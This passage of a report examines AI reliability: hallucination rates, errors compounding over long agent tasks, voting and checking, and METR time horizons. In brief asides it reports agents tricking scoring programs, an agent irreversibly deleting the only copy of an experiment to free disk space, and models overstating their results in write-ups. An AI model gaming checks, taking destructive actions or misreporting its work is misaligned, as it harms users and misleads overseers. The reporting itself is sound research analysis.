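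On NQ-Open, the selector still beat the filter on average, but 43% of the answers it showed were wrong, and the system would have scored better under the study's rule by declining every question. A selector that works on trivia will not necessarily work on other questions. The true error rates are probably somewhat lower than the table shows, because the automatic grader accepted only listed answers. A human review of 150 responses found 40 that the grader had wrongly marked as errors, but correcting them barely changed the selector's advantage on trivia.

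Reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results across 12 training runs. One difficulty, according to Terven and colleagues, is that the model learns nothing from the penalty for answering if none of its responses to a question is "I don't know". Training scores several responses to the same question and favours those with higher scores, so a penalty that lowers every score equally has no effect.

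Other researchers have had more success with reinforcement learning. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked where the benefit comes from. They compared TruthRL, a training method that scores answers the way AA-Omniscience's net score does, with a separate check that samples several answers and measures whether they agree in meaning. To make the comparison fair, they set both systems to answer the same share of questions. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three question sets.

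TruthRL and the separate check were about equally good at choosing which answers to withhold. The untrained model would have got about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, compared with 85% for the separate check. TruthRL did better overall because its training also improved the model's answers, which removed about five errors for every 100 questions answered.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and added a separate check afterwards. With the same share of questions answered, this produced 1.5 percentage points fewer errors than TruthRL on average, and 8 to 9 points fewer than two other abstention methods. The advantage over TruthRL is small, and about 26% of answers were still wrong. The more useful difference is that users of a separate check can adjust one setting to make the same model answer more or fewer questions. When the researchers retrained the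 models with TruthRL under three different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions answered moved by less than five points in eight of nine cases.

### Checking answers against sources

A system can also compare each claim in a draft with a trusted text. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested this with clinical guidelines for heart disease. A checker flags any claim that the guidelines refute, and the process repeats until the checker finds none. According to the study, the answer may still be wrong at that point, because the checker may have accepted a false claim.

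To estimate how often the checker missed false claims, experts reviewed 100 claims from a pool of 300, including all 11 that an additional judge had disputed and 89 of the other 289. Disputed claims were more likely to be false and were overrepresented in the sample, so the researchers weighted the results. Without weighting, they would have overstated the checker's miss rate about threefold. A hospital that audits only the answers its checker flags would underestimate the miss rate, because it would never review the errors the checker missed.

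Giving a model the source document helps only if the model uses all of it correctly. GDP.pdf, a test from the data company Surge AI, has 100 professional tasks that depend on long documents, and Artificial Analysis supplies the full text with each task. GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the failures may be omissions rather than false statements, and which does more harm depends on the kind of work.

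### Legal work

Law has some of the strictest tests, because one invented fact can spoil an otherwise good document. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, published its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks modelled on how large law firms assign work. The agent gets an instruction and a client's files, and must produce a document for review.

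LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task based on a fictional $458 million takeover of a software company. The agent reads eight major contracts and other documents, finds the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assesses the risks, and drafts a memorandum for the deal team and the board. The marking scheme has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the files, and the agent gets no credit unless it meets all 57.

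Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark on 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. A panel of three AI judges marks each document. In the first edition, an agent could invent a fact and still pass if it met every criterion. The current edition also checks each document against the client's files and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination. Harvey had found that hallucinations were among the main deciding factors when legal experts chose between two otherwise thorough documents.

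On this test, Artificial Analysis puts the lowest rate at 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about three or four across all 120 tasks, for GPT-6.2 Astra at its medium setting. The rate is far below the closed-book error rates, as one would expect when the facts are in the files. However, AI judges may miss some hallucinations, and the rate does not measure whether the documents were complete.

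### How much accuracy a use needs

The scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues gives a rough way to decide whether an error rate is low enough. If 2% of a system's answers are wrong, it gives 49 right answers for every wrong one, so using it unchecked is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than 49 times as much harm as a right answer does good. On the hard AA-Omniscience questions, Fable 5.2 gives between six and seven right answers for every wrong one, so the harm from a wrong answer can be only six or seven times the benefit of a right one.

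A 2% error rate may be acceptable for drafting, because a lawyer who was going to read the draft anyway can correct a wrong date in a minute, and the draft may have saved hours. The same rate is too high for filing without review, where a false statement could lose the case or bring a penalty from the court. Even at 0.03 material hallucinations per document, a firm that filed 1,000 unreviewed documents a year would file about 30 material hallucinations.

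The forecast's first claim, that people cannot depend on these systems where accuracy matters, is therefore still true of documents filed without review. It is much weaker for work that someone checks, and error rates have been falling. Even with a low error rate, the time saved depends on how long checking takes, because a reviewer has to check all 100 statements to find the two that are false. The system saves no time if checking a document takes as long as writing it.

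## How errors build up over many steps

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code, before anyone checks its work. An error rate that would be tolerable in a single answer can spoil the whole job. The forecast claims that frontier models will keep failing at long tasks. Whether they do depends on how these errors add up and whether the agent can undo them.

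In the simplest model, each step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and one failed step ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the number of steps that an agent completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps without an error, a 37% chance of finishing 100, and about one chance in 23,000 of finishing 1,000. At 99.9% accuracy, it has about a 50% chance of finishing 693 steps without an error.

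### Two readings of one formula

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this reasoning against language models in a debate at New York University in March 2023. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each chosen based on the tokens before it. If every token carries a small risk of error and the model cannot recover from errors, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with the answer's length.

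Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) started from the same assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and reached a hopeful conclusion. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete. To go from 32 steps to 64, a model must raise its accuracy per step from 97.9% to 98.9%. Doubling again to 128 steps takes only another half a percentage point. A benchmark of single steps would therefore show shrinking gains even as the length of task the model could finish kept doubling. An investor who watched only such benchmarks might wrongly conclude that progress had stalled.

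The arithmetic is consistent with both readings, so the dispute is about whether the per-step error rate can keep falling. If it stayed at one in 1,000, the longest tasks that models could complete half the time would level off at about 700 steps. LeCun's version also assumes that any wrong token ruins the answer, which is hard to reconcile with models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning, abandon false starts and still reach the right answer.

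### A half-life for AI agents

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used minutes of human working time instead in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a skilled person would need for the task. The chance of success then falls exponentially with the length of the task, so doubling the length squares the chance. The agent's half-life is its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

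If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T₅₀). Setting this equal to a required success rate s gives the horizon for that rate:

T(s) = T₅₀ × ln s / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. For 99% success the ratio is 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. At the seven-month doubling time that METR had then measured, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50%.

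Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the difference was within the margin of error. The formula fits GPT-5 less well. The model's 50% horizon of more than two hours would imply an 80% horizon of at least 38 minutes, but Hobbs and colleagues gave 26 minutes.

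Human success also fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. People in METR's data completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different abilities.

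In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used the Weibull distribution. In this distribution, a parameter, k, describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people.

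The change matters most at the level of reliability a bank or a hospital would want. The table shows the results of both versions for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Success rate | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 hours | 74 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
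| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

The last row is unreliable. METR's own curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, but Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. There are too few measurements at such high success rates to choose between the two curves.

The average failure rate may fall only because agents fail the harder tasks first. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 10%, so the average risk starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes, the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks. Most of the remaining tasks are easy, and the average risk is about 1.5%, even though the risk within each task stayed the same. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of the kind METR and Ord use, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within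 each task, so researchers have to study what happens during tasks to find out.

### How earlier steps affect later ones

Sinha and colleagues designed a task simple enough that models could not fail for lack of planning or knowledge. The model gets a list that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this experiment, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns.

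Accuracy on individual turns also dropped as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so length alone did not explain their drop in accuracy. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made, and making the models larger did not help. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a string of mistakes with another mistake.

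Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not become much more error-prone after earlier mistakes. On turn 100, they were about as accurate when every previous answer was wrong as when every one was right. Deleting old turns also helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their answers did not fully stop earlier mistakes from leading to new ones.

In another test, the researchers named many words at once and measured the longest sum a model could complete with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, managed at most six words. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,750 additions. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and adding numbers is much easier than running a project, but the gap between them shows how quickly a per-step error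 rate can fall.

A model can be more likely to make a mistake in the early steps of a task when the task is longer. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, chains of simple sums in which each result feeds into the next. Each of the 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model attempted each version eight times, and got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but 573 of 800 long ones. The gap was 31.5 percentage points for a second small model on chains of 48 and 96 steps.

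The main cause appears to have been the longer lists of numbers in the question, although they added only 144 tokens for the first model. When Zhao supplied the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the model's error rate returned to that of a short task. These results come from two small models and one artificial task, so they don't establish how large the effect is in frontier agents. They do show that p can depend on the length of the job, contrary to the simple formula.

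### Comparing long tasks with short ones

Long tasks fail more often simply because errors compound, so a drop in success doesn't by itself show an extra weakness. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose testing for one by first measuring how often the agent completes matching short tasks. If it completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, it should complete all four 0.8^4, or 41%, of the time. Compounding alone would explain a result near 41%. A result of 10% would suggest a problem with the long task itself, such as damage from earlier edits or a growing record that distracts the agent. If the result is above 41%, the agent may be recovering from some of its errors.

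This test weakens a claim made earlier in the year by Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) in *Beyond pass@1*, that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict. They made 23,392 attempts with ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more.

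To make that prediction, they treated tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long as the shortest ones, so they raised each model's success rate on short tasks to the fourth power. The table applies their rule to half of the models.

| Model | Success, up to 5 minutes | Predicted success, 30–120 minutes | Observed success, 30–120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
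| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |

Eight of the ten models beat the prediction. GLM-4.5 Air missed it by less than the margin of error, and only Qwen3 30B, one of the two examples that Khanal and colleagues worked through, fell well short. The researchers counted tasks of 5 to 30 minutes as twice as long as the shortest ones. On these, six models fell short, most of them weaker ones, but the three strongest again did better than predicted. The rule is also lenient, because half an hour is six times five minutes, and a higher power would lower the predictions further.

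The short and long tasks were also not well matched. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. The study is good evidence that agents are less reliable on long tasks, but only weak evidence that the drop is larger than compounding errors would explain.

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) achieved a closer match in *ChainSWE*. They assembled 304 real bugs from 54 programming projects into 100 chains. The bugs in each chain involve overlapping code and appear in the order in which the original developers fixed them. In one condition, the agent started each bug from code that already contained the developers' fixes for the earlier bugs. In the other, it started from code that contained its own previous fixes.

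Success per bug fell from 58.9% to 36.5%, averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the agent's record of its work, and it fell in all 21 combinations. In one chain, an agent fixing the first bug also rewrote three unrelated files. The next bug affected two of them, and all eight of its tests failed. In another chain, the proper fix covered five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report, so a later fix failed even though it was correct. The agents began each bug with a fresh conversation. Letting them keep the old one made almost no difference, with success at 36.9%, so the harm came mostly from the altered code and not from a growing transcript.

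The share of chains in which the agent fixed every bug fell only slightly, from 20.0% to 17.0%. This is the figure to use in the comparison with a prediction that Peng and colleagues recommend, and it suggests only a small extra problem. The most likely explanation is that most of the harm fell on chains that had already failed. An agent that botches the first bug has failed the chain and then does worse on the remaining bugs too, while an agent that fixes it properly has good code to work on. The added harm is therefore small for someone who needs the whole chain fixed, but large for a company that values each repair.

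### Mistakes that go uncorrected

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the step where each run first went wrong. In software engineering, agents made mistakes on 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step and 40.4% of steps that followed a mistake. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

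Some of this clustering follows from how mistakes were defined. A step counted as a mistake if it led away from any path to a solution, so an agent following a bad plan could add a mistake with every step. Hard tasks also produce more mistakes throughout a run. Still, the share of mistakes that were new, rather than consequences of earlier ones, fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

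After a first mistake, agents failed to complete the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed anything was wrong. Rahman and colleagues conclude that long tasks are dangerous because agents rarely correct the first mistake, not because they make mistakes more often. Their explanation leaves out the roughly 43% of failed runs that went wrong gradually, with no single turning point.

Recovery from errors depended heavily on the agent's environment. Software agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes in their own reasoning, yet solved 72% of their tasks, because failing tests or error messages alerted them. Computer-use agents usually noticed something was wrong but solved only 19% of theirs, because they had no comparable way to confirm a fix.

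All this evidence counts against the idea that errors are independent, though the studies disagree about the cause. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning stopped old errors from causing new ones, but the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied, many of them recent frontier models, still tended to follow one mistake with another. This may be because an agent's mistakes can change what it has to work with later. In the adding task, a wrong total is only a line of text, and the model can still add the next number correctly. But if an agent deletes a file or designs a database badly, reasoning better on the next step does not undo the damage. *ChainSWE* supports this explanation, because its agents did badly even with no memory of their earlier work.

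In Zhao's results, which count only runs that had been correct up to that point, Qwen3-8B failed on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of cases when the task ended there and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. An uncorrected mistake cannot explain that gap. Some of the difficulty of long tasks evidently comes from their size, though Rahman and colleagues are probably right that recovering from mistakes matters more in realistic work.

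### Voting, checking and going back

Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding error correction. The simplest method for an AI agent is to attempt each step three times and take the majority answer. If each attempt is right with probability 0.99, and the attempts fail independently, the chance that at least two are right is

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.9997

The error rate falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400. By the formula p^n, the agent now has a 50% chance of completing about 2,300 steps, up from 69, at three times the cost. Five votes per step would raise that to about 70,000 steps.

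In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each copy received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position.

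MAKER kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and faces a single wrong rival, it wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The researchers set k at 3. If the model makes one error in 1,000 attempts, the chance of choosing a wrong move at each step is about one in a billion, and the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, the same model would make about a thousand errors. MAKER completed the puzzle without any. The required k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the cost rises only slightly faster than the length of the task.

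The result shows that a model with a persistent error rate can complete a very long task. But the Towers of Hanoi is unusually well suited to voting. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the work into steps in advance, each with one right answer that the model was very likely to find. They acknowledge that a short computer program could also have solved the puzzle. Most office work has no agreed list of steps, and two good versions of the same paragraph may have almost no sentences in common.

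The number of steps between votes also matters. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of additions a model could complete in one go. The formulas from Meyerson and colleagues suggest a reason. Two attempts at a long sequence will seldom agree on all of it, so the cost of running the model until one answer clearly wins rises exponentially with the number of steps between votes.

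Voting also fails when attempts share the same mistake. If all three attempts make the same error on one step in 1,000, the agent has at best about an even chance of completing 700 steps, even if voting removes every other error. In an early trial, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sample moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, some moves did produce repeated errors, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This filter would not catch a model that has misread its instructions or learned a false fact, and that may give the same wrong answer every time in the correct format.

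A check that does not rely on agreement can catch such errors. If a test detects nine out of ten mistakes, never rejects correct work, and makes the agent try again after each failure, an error rate of 1% per step falls to about 0.1%. The agent then has an even chance of completing nearly 700 steps, up from 69. The check must use information that the agent lacks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that asking a model to correct its own reasoning does not reliably help without outside evidence, such as the result of running a program.

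Using another AI model as the checker has had mixed results. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in a run, and even the best found it in fewer than a third of the failed software and computer-use runs. A small model they trained for this did better. Using it to choose among several attempts at the same task raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on a computer-use test, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software engineering test.

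Once a check finds a mistake, the agent has to return to a point before the mistake. Without checkpoints, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right would need about 23,000 attempts, on average, to get through 1,000 steps. If it can verify and save its work after every ten steps, it repeats only the blocks that fail, and the whole job takes about 1,100 steps plus the checks. Programmers already save versions of their code and run automatic tests, so coding agents can often work this way.

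Some actions cannot be undone. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then finished the project, and the automatic test scored the run as a success. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions in their sample, three quarters of which were irreversible. Backups would have saved the experiment, but they cannot reverse a payment or unsend an email, so actions like these have to be checked before the agent takes them.

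## What tests of long and open-ended work show

The longest job an agent can finish depends on how often it makes mistakes and how often it recovers from them, and no formula predicts either rate for the next model. METR measures this limit directly by giving agents tasks of different lengths and counting how many they complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method, which starts by timing people on the tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to a very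 slow attempt. An agent then gets the same instructions and tries each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program.

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero and t = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon the odds are four to one, so the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, and t = 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

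A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

The table gives 50% horizons on the 228-task set that METR adopted in January 2026. The first five are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

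| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
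| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because few tasks were left that the models could fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Better measurements are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

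### The November 2026 update

METR then added longer tasks and some that a program cannot score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models now reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimated that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. The two end points imply a doubling about every four months, but they come from different sets of tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, described the new level as about a working week, though 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days. Faisal also noted that most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

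These figures show no stall. In the OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues, the stall scenario levels off at four hours, and even the slowdown scenario reaches only two full days by mid-2030. Models are already more than halfway to that two-day level.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, made a more specific forecast of a slowdown. Horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and it predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The reasoning is sound but limited. A developer can multiply a small reinforcement learning budget many times over, but not one that already dominates spending. Horizons were still growing tenfold a year in November 2026, so if the forecast is right, the slowdown should come in 2027.

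### From half the time to four times in five

A model that succeeds only half the time is too unreliable for most paid work, so the 80% horizon may matter more than the 50% horizon. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.18, well below the 0.32 expected from a constant failure rate. This ratio is only approximate, because METR has since raised the 50% figure using a larger set of tasks and, in March 2026, corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

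As in Ord's later analysis, success falls more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies, so users who need reliability have to wait longer. Suppose an agent completes half of all two-hour tasks. If its 80% horizon is 0.18 times its 50% horizon, the 50% horizon has to grow 5.5-fold before the agent completes 80% of those tasks. At the ratio of 0.32 implied by a constant failure rate, it has to grow only 3.1-fold. With the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, the first takes nearly nine months and the second about six. METR finds very similar trends at the 50% and 80% levels, which suggests that agents do reach the higher reliability, but later. It does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

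The 50% success rate also reflects mostly consistent success on some tasks and consistent failure on others, rather than even odds on each task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of attempts at a task, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if repeated attempts were independent.

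Running the agent several times and taking the majority answer therefore helps less than it would if each attempt were independent, because many failures will recur. But a firm that learns which tasks its agent can do may be able to rely on it to complete those tasks far more than half the time.

### How far to trust the horizons

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a person. They estimated each task's difficulty from how all 26 models had done on it, and allowed its relationship with human time to curve. The relationship was close to straight over most of the range, but tasks that took a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for a model than those that took 2. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a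 model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, took a much larger gain.

Nguyen and Fithian's correction mostly changes the estimates for GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth, and when they plotted the models' estimated abilities directly on a suitable scale, the chart was almost identical to METR's.

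More important here, they warn that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond the tasks they studied. If it flattens out among tasks that take several days, horizons could shoot up while models improve only a little. If it steepens instead, horizons could level off while models improve as fast as before, and progress would wrongly appear to have stalled to an investor watching the chart.

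METR treats its human task times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed durations. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. If the human times for every task were off in the same direction, by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 either way. The newest figure could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, though at the current pace a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

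ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short ones, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

### Apple's puzzles, and the proofs that followed

In June 2025, a year before most of these results, a study from Apple persuaded many readers that reasoning models were close to a hard limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles, including the Towers of Hanoi and a river crossing in which certain people must not be left together. Puzzles let the researchers increase the difficulty one disk or passenger at a time without changing the rules, and check every move with a simulator.

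In puzzle tests by Shojaee and colleagues, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, while reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Past a certain puzzle size, both solved almost none. As the reasoning models approached that point, they began to reason less, although they had room to reason more. Giving them the method for the Towers of Hanoi did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in that puzzle but no more than about five in the river crossing, and the researchers suggested that it had seen few river crossings in training.

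Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The 15-disk puzzle takes 32,767 moves, more than the models had space to write out. Some of the larger river crossings had no solution, because a three-seat boat cannot carry six or more pairs across under the rules, yet the study marked the models wrong for not finding one. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the disk moves, several models wrote it correctly.

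The reply does not explain everything, since the models also failed at ten disks, which need only 1,023 moves and fit easily in the models' output. Even a small error rate per step makes it difficult to write a thousand moves without a mistake, and Meyerson and colleagues later got a small model through 20 disks by using voting to choose each move. The collapse was real, but it reflected a limit on writing long lists in one go, without tools or checks.

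Mathematics has since provided a much harder test of long reasoning, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, the Claude model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximations for many optimisation problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

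In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

### Work that no program can score

The same models do much worse where success is a matter of judgment. In one of METR's new tasks, a model designs a test of AI systems that METR could use in its own research, and staff grade the design. They judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, METR now rates the designs of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it rated models' designs "clearly below the bar". Models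 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When staff graded the work against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. They did better at some narrower jobs, and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

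Models have done even worse at original research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence of an ability to invent.

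Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that researchers had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had done the original work judged the results and rejected both.

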